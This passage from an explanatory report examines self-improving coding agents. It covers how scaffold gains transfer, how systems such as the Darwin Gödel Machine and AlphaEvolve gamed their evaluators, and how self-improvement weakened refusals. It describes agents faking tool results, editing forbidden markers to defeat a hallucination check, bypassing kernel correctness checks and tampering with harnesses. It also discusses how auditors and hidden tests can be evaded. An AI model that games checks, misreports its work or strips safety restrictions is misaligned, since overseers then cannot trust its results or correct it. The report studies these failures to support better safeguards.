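| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
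| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini, used in the search | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |

The SWE-bench agent transfers well to other models. Its gain is larger with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the model it evolved on, so its edits can't all be specific to that original model. With o3-mini, the gain is a third of what it was with the original model.

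The Polyglot agent's gain almost disappears with the Claude models, shrinking to 1.2 or 1.3 points, or about three tasks out of 225, which is well within the noise. These results are better explained by edits that mostly made up for weaknesses of o3-mini, though Zhang and colleagues count them as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models.

On Polyglot, replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the unimproved first agent raised the score from 14.2% to 32.0%, slightly more than the whole search achieved with o3-mini. On SWE-bench, however, the newer Claude did no better than the older one in the first agent, where a crude file tool may have held both back equally. It did better only in the evolved scaffold. So it makes little sense to credit a fixed share of the final score to the model and the rest to the scaffold.

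The scaffolds also transfer between kinds of task, though better in one direction than in the other. On Polyglot, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved only four fewer tasks than the agent evolved on Polyglot, so the Polyglot search had found little that was useful for Polyglot alone. Zhang and colleagues also ran a search using only Polyglot's Python tasks. The resulting agent did slightly better on Python and somewhat worse on other languages than the agent from the full search, but it still clearly beat the starting agent and Aider on those languages.

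Newer models have since reached similar scores without a search. In the HGM's largest experiment, the starting agent with GPT-5 mini solved 53.2% of SWE-bench Verified before any evolution. The DGM's best agent scored lower with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though on a different set of tasks. Evolution added 8.2 points for the HGM, compared with 30 for the DGM. Because the two systems started from different scores, the smaller gain doesn't prove that scaffolds matter less for stronger models. But a better starting agent does have fewer obvious faults to fix.

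Gains still occur with current models. In a single run with Claude Opus 5.5, ELITE's edits to mini-swe-agent, a deliberately small agent, raised its SWE-bench Pro score by about 12 points. The run had no control in which the improver stayed fixed.

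## How have these systems gamed their scores, and what stops them?

An agent games its score when it raises the score without doing what people meant it to measure, for example by deleting a failing test so that its code seems to pass. Scoring well because the tasks happened to be easy doesn't count as gaming. Researchers also call gaming *reward hacking* or *objective hacking*. Zhang and colleagues relate it to Goodhart's law, which is named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually quoted in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

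Joar Skalse and colleagues gave a formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They wrote it for policies, which are rules for choosing actions, but it works for agents too. Let $S(a)$ be the score of agent $a$, and let $U(a)$ be how well the agent does what people actually want. The score is *hackable* over a set of agents if the set contains two agents, $a$ and $b$, such that

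$$S(a) < S(b) \quad \text{and} \quad U(a) > U(b)$$

Replacing $a$ with $b$ then raises the score but gives people a worse agent. For example, $a$ might fix 8 of 10 bugs and score 8, while $b$ fixes none but makes the test program report 10.

Skalse and colleagues proved that such pairs are hard to avoid. If the set contains every possible policy, including those that choose at random, a score is safe only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. Both rewards are weighted sums of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Policies can vary these frequencies smoothly, so unless one sum is constant or the two always rise and fall together, some small change will raise one and lower the other. With a finite set of policies, useful safe scores do exist. A search over code tests a finite number of agents, so the theorem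 doesn't make gaming inevitable, but nobody knows in advance which agents the search will try.

The definition covers more than loopholes. It also applies when a score simply leaves out something that people care about, such as security.

### Why a search finds loopholes

A search can find a loophole without any intention to cheat. Suppose one edit in 200 happens to exploit a flaw in the evaluator. The chance that 1,000 independent edits include at least one of these is

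$$1 - \left(\frac{199}{200}\right)^{1000} \approx 99.3\%$$

For a run of 80 edits, the length of the DGM's main experiments, the chance is 33%.

Selection then favors the exploit. If honest scores range from 40% to 60% and the exploit scores 100%, a loop that always builds on the highest scorer will base every later version on the exploit. The DGM picks parents at random, so it relies less on any one version, but it still favors higher scores. A version with a gamed score of 90% would be about twice as likely to be picked as one with an honest score of 50%, if neither had any children yet.

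The rate of one in 200 is only an illustration. A language model's edits aren't random, because the model was trained on a lot of test code and may detect a weakness in an evaluator it can see. The real rate therefore depends on the model, the task and what the agent can read.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine and the missing markers

Zhang and colleagues found that when a conversation grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as text, without using the tool. In one log, it reported that six Django tests had passed, although it hadn't run any. The fake result stayed in the conversation, so the agent carried on as if its change had worked. SWE-bench runs its own tests, so a fake log in the conversation doesn't raise the score. Sakana AI describes this behavior as the DGM hacking its reward function, which is a loose use of the term.

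The gaming came later, when the researchers ran a separate search to see whether the DGM could fix the problem. The agent's code put special markers in the log whenever a tool really ran. The evaluator looked for these markers in the model's own text, where a marker meant that the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn up to two points per task, one for a log without fake calls and another for using tools every time it called the model. Its score was the average over three SWE-bench tasks.

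After 150 iterations, the two best agents were node 96, which scored 1.67, and node 114, which scored a perfect 2.0. Node 96 came from a line of agents that first improved how tool calls were logged. Later agents in that line tried several remedies, such as deleting a tool result from the model's text if the tool had never run. Zhang and colleagues count node 96 as an honest partial solution, although deleting these fake results may also remove the text the evaluator checks for.

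Node 114 got its perfect score after only two edits. The second edit removed the markers, which the agent had been told not to change, and recorded each tool call in a different format. The evaluator then found no markers in the model's text, and the model could go on inventing results.

The edit looks like ordinary tidying. A comment in the code describes it as a switch from text markers to a structured format, and nothing in the edit mentions the score. So we can't tell from it whether the model meant to defeat the check, but the edit games the score either way.

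Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents during self-modification because they found that agents gamed their scores more often when they could see it. The paper doesn't report how much more often. Hiding the code didn't stop node 114, because the check relied on markers produced by the agent's own code, which the agent could edit.

The researchers caught the false success by reading the edit, which the archive had stored. Sakana AI says this case was easy to detect but preventing such attempts needs more work. One fix could be for the sandbox to record which tools run, since that record would be outside the agent's code and self-modification couldn't change it.

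### Sakana AI's kernels that were too fast

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and an evolutionary search to write kernels for Nvidia chips. The company reported that its kernels could run 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Outside programmers soon reran some of them and found that the largest gains weren't real. One kernel with a claimed speed-up of about 150 times was about three times slower than the standard version.

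Sakana AI confirmed the problem. The search had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which in some cases let a kernel avoid the correctness check. It had also found weaknesses in some of the benchmark's tasks. Speed tests are especially vulnerable because a kernel that skips part of the calculation finishes sooner, and only the correctness check stops the search from rewarding kernels that do almost nothing.

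The company repaired the evaluation code and said it would revise its paper. In September 2025, Robert Lange and colleagues published a stricter benchmark called robust-kbench. It tests each kernel under more varied conditions, so a kernel that is correct or fast in only one setting is less likely to pass. Their new system also uses language models to screen kernels for errors.

A kernel can also pass a sound correctness check and still be of no practical use. In an appendix to *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) studied agents that repeatedly optimize code. On KernelBench, the benchmark behind the AI CUDA Engineer's results, 73.8% of the optimizations raised the agent's score without improving performance on the real task. On the programming contests of ALE-Bench, the figure was 46.8%. Besides loopholes, these rates would include a kernel that broke no rule but was faster only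 in the exact setting of the test.

### AlphaEvolve and the mathematicians' checks

AlphaEvolve can't edit the user's evaluator, but it can look for weaknesses in it. According to a blog post by Terence Tao, which *math discovery at scale* reproduces, AlphaEvolve was very good at finding exploits in the checking code. In one problem, he and his co-authors wanted a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. Computers round most numbers, so the evaluator accepted distances that differed slightly. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, which made their distances almost equal.

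The mathematicians had to work hard to build evaluators without such weaknesses. Tao's remedies include exact arithmetic and interval arithmetic, which tracks the smallest and largest values that a rounded number could stand for. The evaluator can then score a candidate by the worst case, so that rounding can't raise its score.

A tolerance can be safe if a proof supports it. The polygon evaluator's tolerance had no such proof, but the one used for the kissing number problem did. In that problem, the evaluator gives every sphere a radius of 1 and adds a penalty of $2 - d$ whenever the distance $d$ between two centers is less than 2, which means the spheres overlap. Rounding often makes a total penalty of exactly zero impossible, so Georgiev and colleagues required a total below about $10^{-20}$, which was small enough for them to prove that an exact solution existed close to the approximate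 one.

Their first problem in the whole study went worse. The aim was to find a non-negative function $f$ that makes this ratio as large as possible:

$$\frac{\min_{0 \le t \le 1} \int f(x)\,f(x+t)\,dx}{\left(\int f(x)\,dx\right)^2}$$

The evaluator estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited errors in the estimates. Very narrow spikes in a function, for example, can make such an estimate inaccurate.

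Georgiev and colleagues could tell that the scores were impossibly high because mathematicians had already proved that the ratio can't exceed 0.411. Few coding benchmarks have a proven limit below 100%.

The researchers say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions, which stay constant over intervals of a fixed width. This would exclude some functions, but it would also remove the loophole. The evaluator could calculate the integrals exactly by adding up the steps. It could also find the exact minimum by checking only values of $t$ that are a whole number of steps, because the top integral changes linearly between them. This setup had worked on several related problems.

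For a problem about overlapping triangles, Georgiev and colleagues calculated each area with a geometry library and also estimated it with a separate program that sampled points. A trick that fools one method is unlikely to fool the other in the same way. They also found that AlphaEvolve could exploit evaluators that relied on answers from cheap language models.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes a study in which 11 other mathematicians used the system to set up more than 2,300 experiments over three months. Gaming was still a frequent cause of failure. One program returned a new kind of list with its own definition of length, and the evaluator evidently used that length without checking it. Copying the contents into an ordinary list and counting them would have been safer.

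Before each experiment, a language model checked the setup for known loopholes. Users found this helpful, but gaming still appeared during the searches. Several times, a user thought an experiment was going well and then found that the program was cheating. Users usually fixed this by starting with a short run, looking at what the best programs produced, closing the loophole and starting again. Some also added a second score that counted broken rules. The study doesn't measure how often gaming occurred or how much of it the early check prevented.

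The loopholes cast little doubt on the study's published results, because they are mostly finished mathematical objects that anyone can recheck with stricter code. These results include improvements on 23 of 67 problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

### How common is gaming in self-modifying agents?

The highest published figures come from *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026), which used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to check the code changes from the published runs of five systems. The model looked for *harness tampering*, the paper's term for edits that break one of seven obligations. For instance, a record must match what really happened, a measurement must support the claim it is used for, and an edit must stay within its permitted limits.

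| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | – |
| DGM-H (*Hyperagents*) | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

(AFlow searches for better agent workflows. ScientistOne is an automated research system that edits its workspace but doesn't evolve its own scaffold. The last column is an average over runs, and the published ADAS files don't show which agents descend from which.)

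Wang, Zhang and Shao's definition of tampering ignores both the model's intent and whether the edit helped the agent, so the DGM didn't necessarily game its score in 63% of iterations. For example, an edit that carelessly drops part of a log can count as tampering even if it leaves the score unchanged. About 30% of the findings for the DGM concern how results are recorded. The DGM's agents can't edit the benchmark or the archive, so many of the findings probably concern an agent's own logs and internal tests.

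The auditor also makes mistakes. To measure them, Wang, Zhang and Shao planted pairs of edits in real code changes. One edit in each pair was harmful, and the other did a similar job at the same place without breaking any obligation. Luna found 74.9% of the harmful edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. The false-alarm rate is for single edits, but one iteration can contain many. If an iteration had ten harmless edits, each with a 6.3% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 48%. The true rate is probably lower, because the planted edits resembled tampering more closely than ordinary edits usually do, but the percentages in the table are still a rough guide at best.

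In long runs of the DGM and the DGM-H, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present in the final best agent, so selection doesn't reliably remove the edits that introduced them. This doesn't show that selection favors those edits, because descendants inherit harmless edits too. The DGM's best SWE-bench agent came from six edits. At 1.18 findings per iteration, six ordinary edits would produce about seven findings, so an average of 3.5 is no evidence that tampering helped agents win.

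An agent that remembers its past can also repeat a trick on purpose. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), models played the word puzzle Wordle in series of ten games, with a planted shortcut that revealed the answer. Three models played 20 series each, keeping a memory from game to game. They often needed several games to discover the shortcut, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again. Two other models never used it in this setup. A self-improving system that saves notes for later rounds, as some of the DGM-H's improvers do, could also repeat a trick if one of its notes describes a loophole.

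Gaming can make a measurement almost meaningless even when no one uses it to choose which changes to keep. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model had cheated. The estimate is lower if those runs count as failures and higher if they count as successes, but either way we don't know whether the model could have done the tasks honestly.

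### What do the safeguards miss?

Most developers begin by putting the evaluator where the agent can't edit it, so the agent can't simply write itself a better score. This doesn't fix flaws already in the evaluator, which caused the gaming in AlphaEvolve's experiments. It also fails if the evaluator depends on something the agent can edit, as with the DGM's markers.

Developers can also stop the agent from reading the evaluator, which makes flaws harder to find. The DGM experiment suggests that this helps, but it was small and reported no rates. Hiding the code becomes less effective as a search goes on, because each score reveals a little about how the evaluator works. In a run with thousands of scored attempts, the search may turn up a flaw even if the agent never reads the code.

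Hidden tests give the search a score that the agent doesn't see while it works. The most relevant evidence comes from AIDE², a system that improves an agent whose job is to improve other programs. Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, describes it in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The agent sees a public score as it works on each task. The search then grades the agent on private data and keeps a rewrite only if that grade goes up. An agent that learns to exploit the public score therefore gains no advantage unless the same trick works on the private data.

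In an eight-day run, the improver proposed 99 rewrites and the search kept seven. The researchers then measured gaming on a type of task the search hadn't used, in which each agent tried to speed up kernels run in isolation. They put the resulting kernels into programs that train neural networks to see whether the speedups remained. The first agent gamed the score in 55% of 38 cases, the final agent in 32%, and an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years in 39%.

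The fall from 55% to 32% is from 21 cases to 12, or about two standard errors if the cases are independent. They may not be, because more than one case can involve the same kernel. The final agent leads the human-built one by only three cases. The experiment also had no comparison run that selected agents by their public scores, so it can't show that the private grade caused the fall. Another possible cause is a sentence the search added to the agent's prompts, which reminds the model that a private test will score its work and that it should prefer robust solutions.

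One of the agent's edits is hard to classify as a repair or an exploit. The private scoring script for one task crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the agent's code now includes a patch that lets the other cases finish. Srikanth and colleagues consider it a repair, which seems fair because the script was clearly broken. But this means the agent's code could affect how a private score was calculated, and a harmful patch might have worked the same way.

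A hidden test doesn't help if it has the same flaw as the visible one. For example, a kernel that exploits a memory flaw to bypass the correctness check can do so on any input. A different kind of test, such as running the kernel inside a full training program, is more likely to expose the cheating. The search can also start to overfit to the hidden test if its scores are used to select changes.

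Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM in sandboxes with limits on running time and network access. The sandboxes protect the computer that runs the experiment, but not the score. Node 114 gamed its score without leaving its sandbox. To protect the score, the evaluator also has to be isolated from the candidate. For example, it can run the candidate as a separate process and accept only plain numbers or text in return. This would have blocked the list that redefined its own length.

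A stored lineage lets people trace a suspicious score to the edit that produced it and discard every version that inherited the edit. This worked for node 114 only because somebody looked. An AlphaEvolve experiment can produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, the mathematicians mostly judged programs by score charts and pictures of the programs' output, not by reading the code.

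Human reviewers found the problem in all three cases. Outsiders were able to find it in Sakana AI's kernels because the company had published the code. But reviewers can disagree about what matters. Zhang and colleagues monitored the DGM's changes and found no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior, while Luna flagged almost two-thirds of the iterations. Both can be right, because an edit can spoil a log without being malicious.

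Reviewers can start by checking sudden jumps in the score. All three cases had suspiciously good scores. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues tested one remedy in which the agent criticizes its own work, either at random moments or after a large jump. This can miss an exploit that raises the score by only a few points, or one that the agent fails to recognize.

A separate model can read every edit, as Luna did. In Wang, Zhang and Shao's tests, the larger GPT-5.6 Sol found 86.7% of the planted edits, compared with Luna's 74.9%, but it cost about 30 times as much and raised more false alarms. Even a fairly accurate auditor isn't enough for a long search. If one edit in 200 exploits a flaw, as before, and the auditor misses a quarter of the exploits, the chance that at least one exploit gets past it in 1,000 edits is about 71%. If the search keeps only the edits that pass, it also begins to select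 for exploits that the auditor can't recognize.

Checking only the winning agent takes far less work. The DGM's best SWE-bench agent was produced by only six edits, and a programmer could read them all in an afternoon. Such a check wouldn't recover the money already spent on gamed versions, and it might leave no legitimate winner, but it could stop people from publishing or using an agent with a false score.

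## What does an honestly earned score fail to measure?

Even an honestly earned score can overstate how useful an agent is, including when the gain repeats on new tasks from the same benchmark. The benchmark's tests may reject correct fixes or accept incomplete ones, and they usually don't check whether the code is maintainable. An edit that helps an agent fix bugs can also make it more likely to comply with requests for malicious programs, and a bug-fixing benchmark won't detect that.

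### Tests that reject correct fixes

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having experts review 1,699 SWE-bench problems and keeping 500. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Its model o3 had failed to solve 138 of the 500 problems consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each of these problems, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

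In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests require a detail missing from the description. One problem is to make a diagram tool read Python type hints, which label the kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests check for behavior outside the description. One such task comes from a code change that fixed three bugs in a mathematical function, but the task's description covers only one.

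The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that a strong model often failed. If the 362 problems it didn't audit were all sound, the flawed share would be 82 of 500, or 16.4%, but the real share could be higher.

OpenAI also found signs that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6 points on the benchmark. One of them, from Django, needs a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description doesn't explicitly require. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. When OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark, each reproduced details of some problems or their fixes. OpenAI's published examples come from Django and Astropy, two of the three projects in the DGM's 200 tasks. However, the audit didn't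 cover the older Claude model that the DGM used.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. A review by AI agents and a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers counted 249. Some of these tasks are too easy to pass because their tests are weak and can accept an incomplete fix. The engineers most often chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. The best models had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones.

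### What flawed tasks do to a measured gain

A task that no agent can pass lowers the scores of parent and child alike. Suppose such tasks make up a share $f$ of the benchmark, and the two agents solve shares $p_{\text{parent}}$ and $p_{\text{child}}$ of the rest. The measured gain is then

$$(1-f)\,(p_{\text{child}} - p_{\text{parent}})$$

With $f = 16.4\%$, agents that solve 24% and 60% of the sound tasks would score about 20% and 50%, like the DGM's first and best agents. The score would rise by 30 points, while the share of sound tasks solved would rise by 36. Zhang and colleagues assumed that every task in SWE-bench Verified could be solved. If some can't be, their result understates the improvement.

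These flaws matter more at high scores. An agent that scores 50% still has many sound tasks left to solve, but at 80%, most of the remaining tasks may be flawed. OpenAI's conclusion that higher scores no longer show better programming is about models in that upper range, where the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

A benchmark flaw that rewards a particular habit can raise a child agent's score without any real improvement, if the child has picked up the habit and its parent hadn't. If 10% of tasks reward the habit and the child passes half of those because of it, its score rises by 5 points. For example, an agent that makes unrequested changes to any function it edits will pass more tasks whose tests check for behavior the task didn't request, though many reviewers would object to the changes. Weak tests favor an agent that stops as soon as the reported example works.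 SICA's score also rewards low cost and speed, so this agent would outscore a more thorough one that passed the same tests.

A parent agent and its child run on the same model, so both benefit from any fixes the model has memorized. But an edit that gives the model more attempts could help the child reproduce more of those fixes.

Researchers can look for these effects by removing the flawed tasks and recalculating both scores, or by testing the agents on a benchmark with different flaws. The DGM's best SWE-bench agent also doubled the starting score on Polyglot, so at least part of its improvement doesn't depend on SWE-bench's tests. The results on SWE-bench Pro are harder to interpret. In the ELITE experiments, the HGM's agents solved about 53 of 60 Pro tasks but gained almost nothing on other benchmarks. If 30% of those 60 tasks were broken, the agents passed at least 11 broken ones. They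 may have learned habits that suit Pro's tests, but ELITE's agents did nearly as well without using the tasks in their search, so such habits can't be the whole explanation.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

In open-source projects, a maintainer decides whether to merge a proposed change into the main code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared this kind of judgment with test results. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its attempts, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged as it stood. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish one of the four, compared with an average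 of 1.3 hours that people had taken on the original tasks. Both projects have high standards, so the agent might do better elsewhere.

In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores (standard error 2.7). Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

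Some rejections were about style, but others were for patches that broke other code or didn't fix the bug. The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid fix for only one problem. OpenAI's reviewers checked whether the tests could reject a correct fix, while METR's maintainers checked whether a particular patch was correct. Both findings can be true because a patch that fails an unfair test can also be wrong.

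METR doesn't take its result as proof that the models can't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer would revise a rejected patch, and METR thinks better prompts could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a commenter in the online discussion *Are LLMs not getting better?* objects that the study misses a jump in quality with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In June 2026, Cognition, which sells coding agents, published a benchmark scored by maintainers' standards. According to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a company blog post, Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the benchmark's hardest tasks, scoring 13.4%. That suggests the gap hasn't closed for hard tasks, but it is weak evidence about ordinary ones.

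A patch that needs more work may still save time for its user. METR found in early 2025 that experienced developers were slower when they used AI, but that result is old. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which makes the effect harder to study by measuring time per task.

These studies tested ordinary agents, so they can't show whether evolved agents write better or worse code, but they suggest what selection by tests would miss. In METR's 2025 sample, poor documentation and formatting were about as common in patches that passed the tests as in those that failed. If that holds more widely, selecting for passing tests will neither fix these faults nor make them much worse. It will also miss some improvements. In the 2026 study, the main change from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was better code quality. A scaffold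 edit with the same effect would barely raise an agent's SWE-bench score, so the DGM would be hardly more likely to build on the edited agent.

### Security holes in saved tools

Code can also pass its tests and still be unsafe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *misevolution* for self-improvement that has harmful side effects. One of its experiments gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and the agent could save the tool it wrote. The second task was similar but had a security risk. For example, the archive might contain a file whose path starts with `../`, so unpacking it could overwrite something important outside the chosen folder. A tool that doesn't protect against this can still pass every test that uses an ordinary archive.

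Across eight models, an LLM judge rated the agent's work on the second task unsafe in 65.5% of cases. In about half of these, the saved tool was vulnerable. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. There is no matching figure for agents that write a new script each time, which might make the same mistakes. So the experiment shows that saved tools are often insecure, but not that saving them makes an agent less secure. However, a saved flaw returns whenever the agent uses the tool, and in a self-improving system the agent's descendants inherit it.

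### Do agents refuse less after improving themselves?

Shao and colleagues also tested whether self-improvement makes coding agents more willing to write harmful code. They used RedCode-Gen, a benchmark of requests for malicious programs, on two systems whose model weights stayed fixed. SE-Agent worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and summarized its experience as strategies, which went into its prompt. AFlow spent 20 rounds looking for a better workflow for short programming problems. The researchers then tried adding a warning to each improved system. They told SE-Agent to treat its memories only as references, and they told the AFlow step that chooses the final answer to consider safety.

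| System | Requests refused | Harmful requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent, before | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| SE-Agent, after | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| SE-Agent, after, with a warning | 66.9% | 13.1% |
| AFlow, before | 36.3% | 54.4% |
| AFlow, after | 5.6% | 83.1% |
| AFlow, after, with a warning | 13.1% | 77.5% |

The percentages are consistent with a set of 160 requests, and drops this large in a set that size are very unlikely to be due to chance. The cause is less certain for SE-Agent, because the comparison is between prompts with and without the strategies. Any long text about completing coding tasks might have had some of the same effect.

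For AFlow, one possible cause is the new workflow's last step, which picks the best of three generated answers. Shao and colleagues found that this step can pick the more detailed answer even when it is more harmful. In one case, it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages to simulate doing so.

Repeated attempts can also reduce refusals by themselves. If each attempt has a 36.3% chance of refusing, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all three refuse is

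$$0.363^3 \approx 4.8\%$$

This is close to the measured 5.6%, though partly by coincidence, because real attempts at the same request aren't independent. Still, a feature that looks harmless can remove many refusals.

The DGM's best SWE-bench agent makes up to three attempts when its answers are empty, and a refusal would normally leave the answer empty. If the attempts were independent, a model that refuses 80% of the time would refuse all three times in only about 51% of cases. The retry edit wouldn't look suspicious to a reviewer, so only a test with harmful requests could show how much it affects refusals.

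### Later evidence

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) studied agents that save reusable procedures, called *skills*. Saving skills improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 of 21 combinations of agent and method, and increased harm on malicious tasks in 17. A record of one successful attempt can preserve an unsafe step along with the useful ones. The combinations all used the same model, so they aren't 21 independent tests. The study also varied how much malicious material the agents encountered, so the results don't show that practice on ordinary bugs would have the same effect.

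A single rewarded mistake can make an agent's later behavior worse. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that remembered earlier conversations. It behaved safely until, between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with high ratings, and its behavior quickly got worse. *MemEvoBench* (2026) finds that attacks succeed much less often when the agent has no memory. The benchmark's developers constructed the memories, so the results show how models respond to bad memories, not how often agents form them.

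Models that retrain themselves have a similar problem. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) followed three models through 500 steps of self-training, and the share of harmful requests they refused fell from 96–99% to about 70–75%. The DGM doesn't retrain its models, so this would be a concern only for a version that did.

### Could the harm grow over generations?

Zhang and colleagues warn in the DGM paper that if a benchmark leaves out qualities such as safety and robustness, the loop could amplify *misalignment*, a mismatch between what an agent does and what people intend. They also worry that repeated edits could make the agent's code too complex for people to understand or control. They therefore consider a higher benchmark score necessary but not sufficient.

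The simplest way this could happen is for small losses to add up. If the score doesn't measure refusals, it won't drop when an edit weakens them, and later versions of the agent will inherit the weakness. If every edit in a lineage removed 2% of the remaining refusals, 89% would be left after six edits and 36% after 50. The DGM's best SWE-bench agent is only six edits from the start, so small losses would have had little chance to accumulate.

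Damage would be amplified in a stronger sense if the damaged agent made more damaging edits than its parent would have. For example, an agent that has lost one safety check might be more likely to delete others. Shao and colleagues found that damage accumulates gradually in models that train themselves, but they didn't test whether a less careful agent writes more harmful edits. In the DGM, o1 proposes most of the changes using a fixed prompt, which may limit this effect.

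### Scoring several qualities at once

An obvious response is to add the missing qualities to the score. Zhang and colleagues suggest this for safety and transparency. They cite AgentBreeder, described by J Rosser and Jakob Foerster in 2025, which runs an evolutionary search over scaffolds and scores them for safety as well as capability. Robeyns and colleagues suggest that SICA could test each new version for safety before that version makes the next edit.

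Combining the scores means deciding how much weight to give each. Under SICA's formula, for example, saving 30 seconds per problem raises the score as much as solving 5% more of the problems, so a version that solves 4% fewer but is 30 seconds faster would score higher. Users would disagree about whether that version is better.

The same problem arises with safety. Let $p$ be an agent's coding score, $r$ the share of harmful requests it refuses, and $w$ the weight on coding:

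$$S = w\,p + (1-w)\,r$$

Suppose an edit raises $p$ by 10 points and lowers $r$ by 45, as much as SE-Agent's refusals fell. The combined score still rises if $w$ is above $45/55$, or about 0.82. A developer who cares mostly about coding could easily choose a weight of 0.9 without realizing that it allows such an edit.

A search can avoid weighting the qualities by keeping their scores separate and dropping an agent only if another is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. This works well with two or three qualities but not with many. If the qualities are unrelated and there are no ties, the chance that one of two randomly chosen agents beats the other on every quality is one in two with two qualities, but only about one in 500 with ten. The search would then keep almost every agent, and somebody would still have to choose one to use.

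A minimum standard is often simpler. For instance, the search could reject any version that refuses fewer than 19 of 20 harmful requests. An agent that refuses 54.4% of such requests would pass this test only about once in 11,000 times, so 20 requests are enough to catch a drop as large as SE-Agent's. Detecting smaller drops takes more requests. The standard should stay fixed, because small losses can add up if each child is compared only with its parent. The test also needs harmless requests, because an agent could otherwise pass by refusing everything that looks risky, including legitimate security work.

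Such standards are much harder to set for qualities that people can't measure reliably. Maintainability is partly a matter of judgment, and the maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. Human review is also too slow for a search. In the DGM's SWE-bench run, 41 working agents each attempted at least 60 tasks, about 2,500 attempts in total, compared with the 296 AI patches in METR's study. An LLM judge could read them all, but METR considers it an open question how well such judges can replace tests on subjective work.

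Some protections don't need to be part of the score. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* warns that an agent able to edit its scaffold may remove safety restrictions written there. Its developers keep their safeguards in parts the agent can't change and recommend that people review the evolved code before using it. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a similar design, in which a part of the system that the agent can't modify evaluates the rest and can stop it. That part could block network access or run a refusal test on every new version, but it would need a reliable measure of maintainability to reject code that is hard to maintain.

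## Does each round of improvement speed up the next?

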